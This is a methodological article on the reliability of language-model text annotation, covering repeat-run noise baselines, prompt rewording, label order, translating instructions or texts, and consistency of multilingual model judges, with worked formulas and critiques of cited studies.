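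Agreement over five runs is not the same as the baseline for two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no unusable answers, so its figures allow a conversion. On 2.2% of the articles one run differed from the other four, which means that 4 of the 10 possible pairs of runs disagreed. On another 1.6% the runs split three to two, so 6 of the 10 pairs disagreed. The repeat-run baseline is therefore

0.022 × 0.4 + 0.016 × 0.6 ≈ 1.8%,

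about half the share of articles whose label ever changed. It is close to the 2.4% that Yue and Vance found for Claude Haiku 5.5's toxicity flags. If a translation check with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on these articles found 2% changed labels, it would have found almost nothing.

The Prompt Stability Score measures the same kind of variation with more runs. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026) proposed two forms of it in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*. For the same-prompt form, they ran GPT-3.5 thirty times at temperature 0.1 on up to 500 texts for each of 12 tasks. They treated each run as a separate coder and calculated Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement was high on most tasks and lowest when the model had to guess an American's vote from a profile that left out party and ideology, which gave little evidence for either label.

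Some results are much less stable. *PromptResponse* also cites an experiment by Atil and colleagues in which the accuracy of five models on eight tasks varied by up to 15% between runs, despite settings meant to remove randomness. A baseline from one model and task is therefore a poor guide to another, so the analyst has to measure a new one for each combination.

### Subtracting the noise

Suppose that a text gets a positive label with probability p in one version and q in the other, and that all runs are independent. A run on the first version and a run on the second differ with probability

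B = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

Two runs on the first version differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs on the second with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these two baselines is

W = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q².

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives

B − W = p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)².

If p and q are equal, the expected excess is zero, however noisy the labels are. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, B is 0.42, W is 0.33 and the excess is 0.09, which is (0.9 − 0.6)². With more than two labels, the excess is ½ Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)².

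The correction needs a baseline for each version. In this example, subtracting only the first version's baseline would leave 0.42 − 0.18 = 0.24. If the analyst had called the other version the original, subtracting only that version's baseline would leave 0.42 − 0.48 = −0.06.

A few runs give little information about a single text, but two runs of each version are enough to estimate the average excess disagreement over many texts. This excess is how much more the versions differ from each other than repeated runs of the same version do. Suppose a shop classifies 1,000 letters and their translations twice each. The two original runs differ on 30 letters and the two translated runs on 50, an average of 40. The four pairings of an original run with a translated run differ on 60 letters on average, so the excess is 20 letters, or 2%. Chance can make the estimate negative when the true excess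 is small, so it needs a confidence interval from a bootstrap that resamples whole texts.

The excess is an average squared difference in probability, not the share of texts that the shift affected. An excess of 1% could mean that 10 texts in 1,000 switched from certainly negative to certainly positive. It could also mean that every text's probability moved by 10 percentage points, although the baselines would then be higher. If they all moved upwards, the model would flag about 100 more texts per 1,000, which is far more serious than a reader would expect from "1%". The analyst should therefore also compare the share of each label in the two versions.

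The formula also fails if the runs are not independent. For example, if a provider returns a stored answer when a request is repeated, the baseline will be too low and the excess too high. Turning off this storage avoids the problem, and alternating between the versions reduces the risk from model updates.

At temperature zero there is little noise to subtract, but a near tie between labels can still make a small shift in probability look like a large effect. Suppose a text's positive label has a probability of 51% in the original and 49% in translation at T = 1. The text adds only 0.0004 to the total excess at that temperature, but nearly 1 at temperature zero, where its label changes in almost every pair of runs. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a related warning from Miller that a lower temperature may only move the variance elsewhere. In one example,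 the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and temperature zero pushes each to the nearer end, which raises the variance from 1/12 to 1/4. Averaging over runs cannot reduce that variance, because every run gives the same answer.

Majority voting over runs can also hide a difference between the original and its translation. With p = 0.9 for the original and q = 0.6 for the translation, a vote over 101 runs is positive at least about 98% of the time for both, so the voted label hardly ever changes. But a pipeline that runs each text once would give a negative label 10% of the time for the original and 40% for the translation. A check should therefore use as many runs per label as the pipeline it tests. If the pipeline takes a vote, the baseline should come from repeating the whole vote.

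### Rewording the instructions

Changing the wording changes the tokens, and the model's probabilities depend on all of them. Barrie and colleagues suggest that a small change in wording can alter which evidence the model counts and how strictly it applies a category. A text that clearly belongs to one category will usually keep its label, but the label may change if the text is near a boundary between categories.

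The reworded form of the Prompt Stability Score uses a separate model, PEGASUS, to paraphrase the instructions while the required answer format stays fixed. PEGASUS produced ten versions at each of 25 temperatures from 0.1 to 5.0, and alpha was calculated across each set of ten. Only the low temperatures test equivalent wordings, since paraphrases at high temperatures can change in meaning or become garbled. Even at fairly low temperatures, agreement fell below 0.8, a rough guide borrowed from human coding, or fluctuated widely on several tasks, including stance towards Donald Trump, the tone of news articles and the issue that survey respondents considered most important.

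Some of this instability came from answer formatting. When Barrie and colleagues removed answers that were not in the required number format, agreement rose sharply on the survey task but barely improved on the voter profiles, so the voter-profile labels themselves were unstable. GPT-3.5 is also far behind current models, which makes the scores more dated than the method. In a smaller comparison, GPT-4o was more stable than an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The full set of tests cost about $158, and 2% of the texts were enough to recover the main trends on most datasets.

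Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, proposes a simpler measure, Inter-Prompt Reliability. It is the share of texts that get the same label under two wordings, averaged over all pairs and reported with the standard deviation across pairs. Liu wrote 20 equivalent instructions for each of two tasks, half formal and half conversational, and ran them on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero. One task was to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person or a number. Depending on the wording, accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 39.2% to 75.6% for Llama. On average, GPT-4o mini gave the same label under two wordings for about 71% of the questions. The two wordings that Liu prints for the best and worst results list the six label names without defining them, so the model has to infer the boundaries between categories.

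The other task was to rate 1,200 political statements on a six-step scale of truthfulness. Liu concludes that labels are more stable here because the model can rely on factual knowledge, but the evidence does not support this well. The high agreement comes from a score that gives partial credit for nearby ratings. When only identical ratings counted, each pair of wordings agreed on only 46–71% of the statements, which is no better than GPT-4o mini's average on the questions. The low standard deviation only means that the pairs disagreed about equally often. Liu reports no repeat-run baseline for this task either, although noise at temperature zero is unlikely to explain differences this large.

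On the question task, voting over ten wordings raised average agreement for GPT-4o mini from 71% to 95%, and Liu reports a gain in accuracy of about 9%. The groups of ten seem to come from the same 20 wordings, so part of the increase in agreement is due to overlap between the groups. Voting also cannot correct an error that occurs with most of the wordings.

A larger experiment in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tests whether texts with unstable labels are also difficult for people. Seven open models labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies under 64 versions of the instructions. Each version includes or omits each of six components, so the versions differ in information as well as wording. The study measures disagreement as the probability that two versions drawn at random give different labels, which is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of versions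 that give a positive label.

For six of the seven models, the disagreement rate was higher on texts where three human coders disagreed. In the studies where the coders agreed more overall, the model disagreement rate rose from 4% to about 16% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 5% to 16% for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral 7B showed no increase. Changed labels can therefore help identify ambiguous texts, but this depends on the model.

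The instructions clearly affect Qwen2.5-7B, but the apparently equal sensitivity of GPT-OSS-20B may be partly or entirely noise. In ten runs at temperature 1, labels on the divided texts changed at least once for 41% of the texts with GPT-OSS-20B and for 2% with Qwen2.5-7B. When a binary label changes at least once in ten runs, between 9 and 25 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree. Two repeat runs therefore disagree, on average, on between 8% and 23% of the texts for GPT-OSS-20B and on at most about 1% for Qwen2.5-7B. If the 64 versions also ran at temperature 1, noise could account for between half and all of the 16% for GPT-OSS-20B.

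### Label order and formatting

Panahi, Kelleher and Nedumpozhimana (2026), in *When LLMs Annotate*, gave six models 750 pairs of Farsi sentences and asked whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Each sentence was tagged with its role, so swapping their order changed neither the instructions nor the question. All six models still reached their highest accuracy with the premise first. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o were the most stable, while open models such as Aya-23-35B more often gave the same wrong label under all eight versions of the prompt. Half of the versions used Farsi instead of English instructions, so the overall stability scores combine the effects of order and language.

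Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested five open models on offensiveness, politeness, irony and emotion, collecting 100 answers per text for each version of the instructions. Among the changes they expected to be harmless, reordering the labels had the largest effect. Typing errors and capital letters in the labels also had measurable effects. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the five by parameters, was the most robust. Older models could be far more fragile. Liu cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changes to capitals, spaces and separators moved accuracy between 3.6% and 80.4%.

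### Comparison with human annotators

Li and colleagues also gave ten versions of the instructions to human annotators for the offensiveness and emotion tasks. Ten people labelled each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the answers to the original instructions was 0.32 for humans and 0.22 for models. This divergence is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution.

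This does not mean that people are more sensitive, because ten answers give a much rougher distribution than 100, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. If a text divides people evenly between two labels, two groups of ten with identical instructions will produce the same counts only about 18% of the time, so the divergence is usually above zero even when nothing has changed. The study had no second group with the original instructions, which would have provided a human repeat-run baseline. The variation between versions is more informative. Its standard deviation was 0.03 for humans and 0.14 for models, so the choice of version made much less difference for humans.

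Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and reversed labels affect people less than models. However, reversing the labels still produced a statistically significant change in people's offensiveness ratings, and one set of misspelled labels did the same for their emotion labels. Asking annotators to take care also changed their emotion labels, although it had little effect on the models. The significance tests treat all answers as independent even though each person labelled 20 texts, so the weaker results are uncertain. Even so, if a model's labels change when an analyst reverses a rating scale, human coders' ratings might have changed too.

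## Translating the instructions, the text or both

Translation changes nearly every word, so it may affect labels more than rewording in the same language does. An analyst can translate the instructions, the text or both, depending on the practical question. A charity may want its staff to write instructions in Ukrainian, a researcher may wonder whether to translate Luxembourgish comments into English first, and a firm opening a German branch may plan to translate both. Results for one of these changes are weak evidence about the others.

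### The two-by-two design

The most informative experiment tests all four combinations of original and translated instructions and text. Suppose the kitchen shop has English instructions and 1,000 English letters with reference labels, and translates the instructions and letters into German. Its model might reach these accuracies.

| | English letters | German letters |
|---|---|---|
| English instructions | 85% | 80% |
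| German instructions | 83% | 84% |

Let a₀₀ be the accuracy with nothing translated, a₁₀ with only the instructions translated, a₀₁ with only the text translated and a₁₁ with both. The difference a₁₀ − a₀₀ is the effect of translating the instructions while the text stays the same, here −2 points. The difference a₀₁ − a₀₀ is the effect of translating the text under the same instructions, here −5 points. Translating both costs only 1 point, because the two effects do not simply add up:

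a₁₁ − a₀₀ = (a₁₀ − a₀₀) + (a₀₁ − a₀₀) + I, where I = a₁₁ − a₁₀ − a₀₁ + a₀₀.

I is the interaction, here +6 points. The model has trouble when the instructions and the letters are in different languages, and translating both removes the mismatch. If the shop had tested only the all-English and all-German versions, it would have found a loss of 1 point and might have concluded that translation is harmless. It would then have got 80% on German letters with its English instructions.

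The same arithmetic works for the share of texts that receive a given label, which can be calculated without reference labels. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so it is harder to estimate than either effect alone. If the two differences are independent and equally noisy, estimating the interaction as precisely as either one takes twice as many texts.

Many studies start with English instructions and text in another language. Translating the text into English changes the text and also removes the language mismatch, so comparing the two versions measures both effects at once. To separate them, the analyst also needs instructions in the language of the text. All the combinations must use the same texts. For this reason, Li and Fang (2026) do not treat differences between languages as effects of language in *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, where 2026 models labeled election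 manifestos in 32 original languages.

*Beyond English* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) extended the design to four parts of the prompt (instructions, text, worked examples and required output), each either in English or in the original language. Its classification task was natural language inference, the same kind of judgement about sentence pairs that Panahi and colleagues asked for in Farsi. For this task, the output was always in the same language as the instructions, which left 12 combinations, 8 with examples and 4 without.

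To measure the effect of one part, Mondshine and colleagues average the difference in score over all pairs of combinations that differ only in that part. In the shop's table, this average is −2 points for translating the letters. But the effect is −5 points with English instructions and +1 point with German ones, so the average describes neither case. The average is a good summary only when the effect of translating one part depends little on the language of the others.

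Mondshine and colleagues tested models from 2022 and 2023, so their results are mainly of historical interest. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on the inference task, the language of any single part of the prompt had almost no correlation with accuracy (no coefficient was larger than 0.14). Yet the best combination of translated and untranslated parts often did much better than translating everything or nothing. In Swahili it reached 73%, compared with about 57% for full translation and about 46% for no translation (both calculated from the relative gains they report).

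They conclude that translating selected parts consistently beats both simpler strategies. However, they picked the best of 12 combinations after seeing the results, and with 250 examples per language, chance alone would usually make the winner look better than a strategy fixed in advance. This could explain the gap in Chinese, where the best combination beat full translation by about 2 points, but the gap in Swahili is too large.

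### Translating only the instructions

Nemkova and colleagues left the texts in their original languages and changed only the instructions. One dataset held Russian and Ukrainian Telegram posts about the war in Ukraine, and the other held English news texts. Half of the posts mentioned human rights violations, and half of the news texts were about attacks on human rights defenders. Professional translators translated one English prompt with worked examples into the other languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Across the two datasets, the instructions were in eight languages, including Lingala and Burmese.

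| Model | Year | Mean F1 | Standard deviation across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash-2.0 | 2024 | 0.800 | 0.011 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 2025 | 0.776 | 0.016 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 0.773 | 0.028 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2025 | 0.687 | 0.027 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 2024 | 0.663 | 0.055 |
| Mistral-7B | 2023 | 0.564 | 0.147 |

The paper's text does not quite match these figures. Nemkova and colleagues write that the first four models all had F1 scores above 0.75, but GPT-4.1-mini's mean is 0.687, much closer to LLaMA's. They also write that both small models' scores varied by about 0.35 to 0.40 between languages. That is plausible for Mistral-7B, but LLaMA's eight averages have a standard deviation of 0.055, so they can span at most about 0.22. The larger range reported for LLaMA may come from one of the two datasets.

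The groups still differ clearly, especially in Lingala and Burmese, the two languages with the least training data. With instructions in either language, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek scored between 0.78 and 0.83, no worse than their averages. LLaMA and Mistral fell below 0.60 and wrongly flagged more than 80% of the texts without violations.

The leading models look less consistent when unanimous labels are counted. On 343 of the 1,000 Telegram posts, all four gave the correct label in every instruction language, and on 10 they all gave the wrong one. On the other 647 posts, at least one label differed from the rest. Some of that is disagreement between models and some is run-to-run noise, but the abstract's description, "near-invariant", fits the F1 scores better than it fits the individual labels. The two small models were unanimously correct on only 53 posts.

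Nemkova and colleagues conclude that "alignment, not scale" determines stability. By alignment they mean the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as its developer intends. Their experiment cannot support this conclusion, because the two unstable models were also the two small ones, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. One of the unstable models, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, was also instruction-tuned, and the methods section describes all six models that way.

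GPT-4.1-mini is some evidence that size is not the whole explanation. It is the smaller version of GPT-4.1, and its scores varied about as little as DeepSeek-V3's, but OpenAI has not published its size. A proper test would compare models from one family at several sizes, with and without instruction tuning. Until someone runs that test, a charity cannot safely assume that a well-aligned small model will be stable or that a large open model will be unstable.

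The effect also depends on which part of the instructions the analyst translates. Gupta, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *How and Where to Translate?*, had five small open models identify what a customer wanted by choosing from a list of candidate descriptions. They left the customer utterances, 6,000 in Hindi and 6,000 in French, untranslated. The prompt also contained the model's role, a set of rules and the candidate list. They compared a prompt with these three parts in English to five versions that translated the role, the rules, both, the candidates, or all three.

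The next table compares the two extremes. The accuracies for the fully translated prompt follow from the relative changes in the paper.

| Model | Hindi, English prompt | Hindi, translated prompt | French, English prompt | French, translated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 38.6% | 34.4% | 28.6% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 40.5% | 39.6% | 43.9% | 38.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo (2024) | 45.4% | 30.3% | 44.3% | 40.3% |
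| BLOOMZ-7b1 (2022) | 30.8% | 28.6% | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| BLOOMZ-7b1-mt (2022) | 30.8% | 30.4% | 18.5% | 20.3% |

Full translation raised accuracy only for the two BLOOMZ models in French, which started below 19%. Translating the candidate list alone lowered accuracy in Hindi for all five models. The models had to copy the chosen description word for word, so a correct choice with one altered word counted as an error. Some of the loss may therefore come from mistakes in copying Hindi text rather than from misunderstanding the customer.

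Gupta and colleagues recommend putting the role and the rules in the customer's language because they found that this generally improved performance. Their table hardly supports that. Accuracy rose in 16 of the 30 cases where they translated the role, the rules or both, and it fell in all six cases for Llama-3.1-8B. For BLOOMZ-7b1 in Hindi, accuracy rose slightly when they translated only the role and by about 1 point when they translated only the rules, but fell by about 1 point when they translated both. These models are weak and old by current standards, so the useful lesson is about method, namely that an analyst who translates "the instructions" should record whether this includes the label names and the answer format.

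### Translating only the text

Translate-test means translating texts into a language that the model handles well, usually English, before classifying them. It lets a researcher use the same instructions for every language. It can also cause classification errors, because the translation may lose information that the label depends on.

For *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society*, Milano, Plum and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to translate 1,524 sentences from comments on a Luxembourgish news site into German, French and English, and partly corrected the results. The instructions stayed in English. The task was to find beliefs about language, such as the belief that Luxembourgish is dying out or that residents must speak it to belong. There were five labels for these beliefs and a sixth for sentences that expressed none of them. Two experts labelled the original sentences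 that came from discussions of language, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.66, so the task is also difficult for people. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label.

| Language of the text | GPT-5 (2025) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Magistral Small (2025) | Qwen3-Next (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourgish | 0.497 | 0.478 | 0.351 | 0.380 |
| German | 0.500 | 0.469 | 0.381 | 0.399 |
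| French | 0.525 | 0.474 | 0.406 | 0.404 |
| English | 0.542 | 0.446 | 0.346 | 0.392 |

English translation raised GPT-5's score by 4.5 points and lowered DeepSeek-V3's by 3.2. Both differences are uncertain because macro-F1 gives every label equal weight, and the five belief labels together cover only 430 sentences, with 49 for the rarest. For GPT-5, the English version, unlike the German and French ones, also had the advantage of matching the language of the instructions. The experiment did not test Luxembourgish instructions, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from that match.

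The instructions also listed the Luxembourgish pronoun *eis* ("us" or "our") as a sign of the identity label, but that word doesn't appear in the English translations. A codebook that refers to particular words, spellings or idioms may need changes before it suits translated text, and the experiment then changes both the instructions and the text.

Milano and colleagues corrected about 700 translations by hand, left the rest mostly as Google Translate produced them, and found no benefit from the corrections. This is a weak test because the corrected and uncorrected sets contain different sentences, but comparing each set with its own Luxembourgish originals also suggests no benefit. On weighted F1, where common labels count for more, GPT-5 gained 3.2 points from uncorrected English translations and 0.3 from corrected ones. The researchers advise keeping the original text, which is sensible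 given that translation brought no consistent gain.

In *Lost in Translation*, Mischinger, Hughes and colleagues (2025) were more favourable about translation. They concluded that classification works as well on translated posts from underground hacking and fraud forums as on the originals. Most of their evidence comes from conventional classifiers trained on labelled examples. In sorting posts by type of crime, such a classifier had an F1 score of 0.85 on Spanish originals and 0.84 on translations. For German, the scores were 0.91 and 0.92. (A summary box in the paper reverses these two differences.) The test sets had only 303 and 337 posts, so a difference of 0.01 amounts to about three posts.

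A second classifier predicted whether posts contained malicious links or files, and scored 0.89 on the originals and 0.88 on the translations. But the originals and translations were converted into numbers by different software, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language.

The evidence about language models is narrower. Mischinger and colleagues had GPT-4 (2023) label 3,411 Spanish and German posts by type of crime, with and without worked examples. Its F1 score was 0.81 on the originals and 0.80 to 0.81 on the English translations. They did not define how close the scores had to be to count as equivalent, and scores can be similar even when many individual labels change. GPT-4 also produced the translations, and it sometimes corrected spelling and interpreted abbreviations correctly. The translations may therefore have been easier to read than the original posts, which could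 offset other losses from translation.

Their most useful check tested the assumption that a label assigned to the original text still applies to its translation. One of the researchers labelled 300 translated posts for each language, and the labels matched those of native speakers for 90% of the Spanish posts and 96% of the German ones. The mismatches the team examined came mostly from doubts about the writer's intent, such as whether a question about a hacking tool was preparation for a crime. This suggests that the translations preserved what the coders needed, although the figures would have been easier to judge if the team had compared them with how often two coders agree on the originals.

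### Translating both

Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, compared an all-English version of each task with an all-Chinese one. They ran GPT-4o (2024) and Qwen3-32B (2025) at temperature zero, 30 times per input, and took a majority vote.

In the first task, the models decided whether interviews stigmatised mental illness. In each interview, a chatbot asked a person about a fictional character with mental health problems. Recall is the share of stigmatising interviews that the model flagged, and precision is the share of flagged interviews that were stigmatising.

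| | Recall, English | Recall, Chinese | Precision, English | Precision, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 42.8% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.7% | 44.1% | 93.0% | 92.7% |

Qwen3 recognised 54 stigmatising interviews only in English and 13 only in Chinese. For GPT-4o, the counts were 31 and 16. The published tests on all interviews imply that hardly any labels changed on the non-stigmatising ones, where Qwen3 was correct only in English 6 times and only in Chinese 7 times, and GPT-4o 7 and 5 times. In total, about 9% of Qwen3's labels and 7% of GPT-4o's changed, and both models missed more stigmatising interviews in Chinese than in English.

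However, the stable precision depends on the prompt, which told the model that it was a competent annotator. In a smaller check without that sentence, precision was about 10 points lower in Chinese than in English for GPT-4o and 8 points lower for Qwen3. Recall was also lower in Chinese, by 14 and 11 points respectively, so the loss of recall is the more reliable finding.

In the second task, the models graded the severity of depression in social media posts as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. GPT-4o underestimated the severity of 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English. For Qwen3, the counts were 46 and 17. These counts exclude posts that a model underestimated in both languages. With those included, the share of underestimated posts rose only from 18.5% in English to 21.7% in Chinese for GPT-4o, and from 12.4% to 15.4% for Qwen3.

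The average grade was too high in both languages. The Chinese versions lowered it, which brought the average signed error closer to zero, from +0.29 to +0.21 grades for GPT-4o. But the average absolute error increased slightly, so the Chinese versions would seem better only if signed error were considered alone.

Xu and Hu suggest that the shifts fit differences in social attitudes to mental illness. However, they measure only a₁₁ − a₀₀, so their results cannot show whether translating the instructions or translating the text changed the labels. The Chinese definitions may be stricter, the translated posts may sound milder, or the labels may change only when both are translated.

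The first possibility is a serious one because the printed prompts define severity differently in the two languages. In English, "severe" includes "clear suicidal ideation", meaning clear thoughts of suicide. The Chinese definition of "severe" lists clear suicidal intent, plans and recent self-harm, but not suicidal thoughts alone, and mild suicidal thoughts without a clear plan or intent count as "moderate". A post that expresses suicidal thoughts but no plan could therefore be severe under the English instructions and moderate under the Chinese ones. The boundary between "mild" and "moderate" also differs. In English, "mild" means only a mild effect on daily life, while in Chinese it covers people who can still partly keep up their daily activities. Both differences would lower the grades in Chinese even if the model applied each set of definitions perfectly.

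There is also evidence that the translation of the posts matters. Xu and Hu replaced the original translator, DeepL, with Google's and repeated the test with fewer runs. For GPT-4o, the counts changed from 43 and 11 to 24 and 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For Qwen3, they were 33 and 10, so the original pattern remained. The missing comparisons, Chinese definitions with English posts and English definitions with Chinese posts, are simple to run. If either reproduced the shift, the part in Chinese would be responsible.

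### When translate-test helps

Whether to translate the text comes down to two quantities. Let aₛ be the accuracy on the original text, aₚ the accuracy on a perfect translation and aₘ the accuracy on the available machine translation. Then

aₘ − aₛ = (aₚ − aₛ) − (aₚ − aₘ).

The first bracket is what the model loses by working in the original language, and the second is what it loses through translation errors. Translate-test helps only if the first is larger.

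In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier on sentences that native speakers had translated from Indonesian into regional languages of Indonesia. The Indonesian originals could therefore stand in for perfect translations. The classifier was Jev (2026), a commercial model that returns a label and a probability instead of generating text. The instructions stayed in English.

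In Buginese, which is very different from Indonesian, using the Indonesian original raised sentiment accuracy by 37.2 points. Machine translation into Indonesian raised it by only 11.7 points, so translation errors reduced the gain by 25.5 points. Translating was still worthwhile in Buginese, but that was the exception. Machine translation significantly lowered accuracy in 6 of the 13 language versions that the researchers could translate this way, although this count does not correct for the number of tests. Using the Indonesian original did not lower accuracy in any regional language, so the machine translator caused those 6 drops.

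The same pattern appears in a larger general-purpose model. In *No One Fits All*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) answer multiple-choice exam questions in ten languages, with and without translation into English. They also report how often at least one of the two answers was correct, so we can calculate the share of answers that translation changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

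| Language | Original | Translated | Correct, then wrong | Wrong, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4% | 86.0% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| German | 84.6% | 85.5% | 5.7% | 6.6% |
| Bengali | 79.9% | 83.0% | 5.4% | 8.5% |
| Swahili | 71.7% | 79.2% | 6.1% | 13.6% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 61.6% | 11.2% | 33.8% |

Translation turned about as many correct answers wrong in Swahili as in German, but it corrected more answers in Swahili because the model had made more errors there. In German, about 12% of the answers changed from correct to wrong or from wrong to correct, while accuracy changed by less than 1 point. Some of those answers would probably also change between repeated runs.

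The 9-point average gain over all ten languages is misleading because more than half of it comes from Korean. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 36.1% on the Korean questions and 84.8% after translation. Wu and colleagues suspect that the models saw too little Korean in training, but DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 72.0% in Sinhala, which has far less text online. A formatting fault in the Korean answers seems more likely.

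Answering exam questions is a different task from annotating text. The exam questions were also originally written in English, and the sentences in Fadli and colleagues' study were originally written in Indonesian. Translating them back partly restores the original wording, which probably makes translation look better than it would on texts that people wrote in Yoruba or Buginese. The Luxembourgish comments and the forum posts were not themselves translations, and translating them brought little or no consistent gain.

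The original text is therefore the better default for widely used languages and recent models. Translation is worth testing when the model handles the language badly. A pilot that labels a few hundred texts with and without translation, then compares each set of labels with the reference labels, can show whether it helps. Wu and colleagues also trained a program to choose the better version for each question. It beat translating everything by only 0.6 points on the exam questions and always needed the model's answers to both versions, so it would rarely be worth the extra computation.

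Using a stronger model may improve accuracy more than translation does. On a sample of the Indonesian data in 12 languages, Fadli and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) was 10.2 points more accurate than Jev without any translation, but it cost several hundred times as much per label.

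## Judging and moderating the same content in many languages

Developers often use one model judge to grade a chatbot's answers in many languages. If the judge is more lenient in Swahili than in English, the chatbot will seem better in Swahili than it is. To test for this, researchers give the judge parallel content, meaning the same questions and answers in every language, and check whether its verdicts match.

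The answers, like the questions, have to be translations of one another. If a chatbot writes a new answer to each translated question, its answers will differ, and different verdicts may be correct.

### From a kappa of 0.3 to 0.95

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three open models as judges on five tasks, including question answering, maths problems and summarisation, in a total of 25 languages. The models judged the datasets' own reference answers, because these already existed in parallel versions. An ideal judge would therefore accept every answer. The abstract gives an average Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement across all the languages, of about 0.3, but the detailed results average only 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

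Eighteen months later, two of the same researchers found much higher agreement with newer models. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) used 311 multiple-choice exam questions in 23 languages. They paired each question once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one, and asked each judge whether the answer was correct. The judges were GPT-6.1, the open model Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, the commercial classifier that Fadli and colleagues tested on Indonesian languages.

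| Judge | Agreement with its English verdicts | Fleiss' kappa | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97.8% | 0.95 | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Jev | 93.4% | 0.81 | 93.6% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 0.63 | 89.9% | 82.5% |

Agreement with English somewhat overstates how well the languages agree with each other. Based on Jev's kappa, two randomly chosen languages agree on only about 90% of the verdicts.

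The rise from 0.3 to 0.95 exaggerates the progress because the first study contained no wrong answers. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers in one question-answering task, so its verdicts in two languages would agree 95.4% of the time by chance. Its kappa of 0.14 therefore means that they actually agreed about 96% of the time. If half the answers had been wrong, as in the newer study, the same agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.92. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the first study, 0.54 on summaries, although its verdicts in two languages agreed only about 79% of the time.

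Raw agreement is easier to compare. By the same calculation, GPT-4o gave the same yes/no verdict in two languages 79–91% of the time, depending on the task, and GPT-6.1 did so about 97% of the time. This suggests progress, but the tasks differ, since an exam question has one correct option, while people can reasonably disagree about whether a summary is good enough to count as correct.

Fu and Liu also tested two ways to make judges more consistent. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised kappa in all four comparisons, though by more than 0.02 in only one. They recommend a majority vote among three open models, which was usually more consistent than the least consistent of the three. But it beat the most consistent model in only 2 of 10 comparisons, so an analyst who can test the judges beforehand would usually do better to use the most consistent one.

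### New errors and corrected errors

A verdict that differs from the English one may be a new error, or it may correct an error that the judge made in English. With yes/no verdicts and fixed reference labels, every change is one or the other. Let c be the share of changed verdicts, n the share that are new errors and r the share that are corrected errors. If a₀ is the accuracy in English and a₁ the accuracy in the other language, then

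c = n + r and a₀ − a₁ = n − r,

so

n = (c + a₀ − a₁)/2 and r = (c − a₀ + a₁)/2.

Liu and colleagues report this split for groups of languages. The next table gives their figures for Jev in the seven low-resource languages, which have relatively little training text. The other rows follow from the formula and the published accuracies.

| Judge and languages | Changed verdicts | New errors | Corrected errors |
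|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1, all 22 | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, all 22 | 14.3% | 10.8% | 3.5% |
| Jev, all 22 | 6.6% | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| Jev, seven low-resource | 11.9% | 10.5% | 1.4% |
| Jev, Albanian | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Jev, Yoruba | 22.5% | 20.6% | 1.9% |

In the low-resource languages, the agreement rate is 88%, and almost all the changes are for the worse, with 10.5% of Jev's verdicts becoming wrong and only 1.4% being corrected. The agreement rate would be the same if those two figures were swapped, so it can't show whether accuracy rose or fell. The averages also combine languages with very different results. For example, Albanian counts as low-resource, but Jev is nearly as accurate in it as in English.

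Agreement also doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. In the low-resource languages, wrong answers that Jev rejected in English but accepted in translation make up 8.25% of all verdicts. Only half the answers are wrong, so this is about one wrong answer in six. Qwen mostly makes the opposite error and rejects correct answers that it accepted in English. If a chatbot gets half its answers right, switching from English to a low-resource language would raise Jev's score for it by roughly 5 to 7 points, even though the answers are no better.

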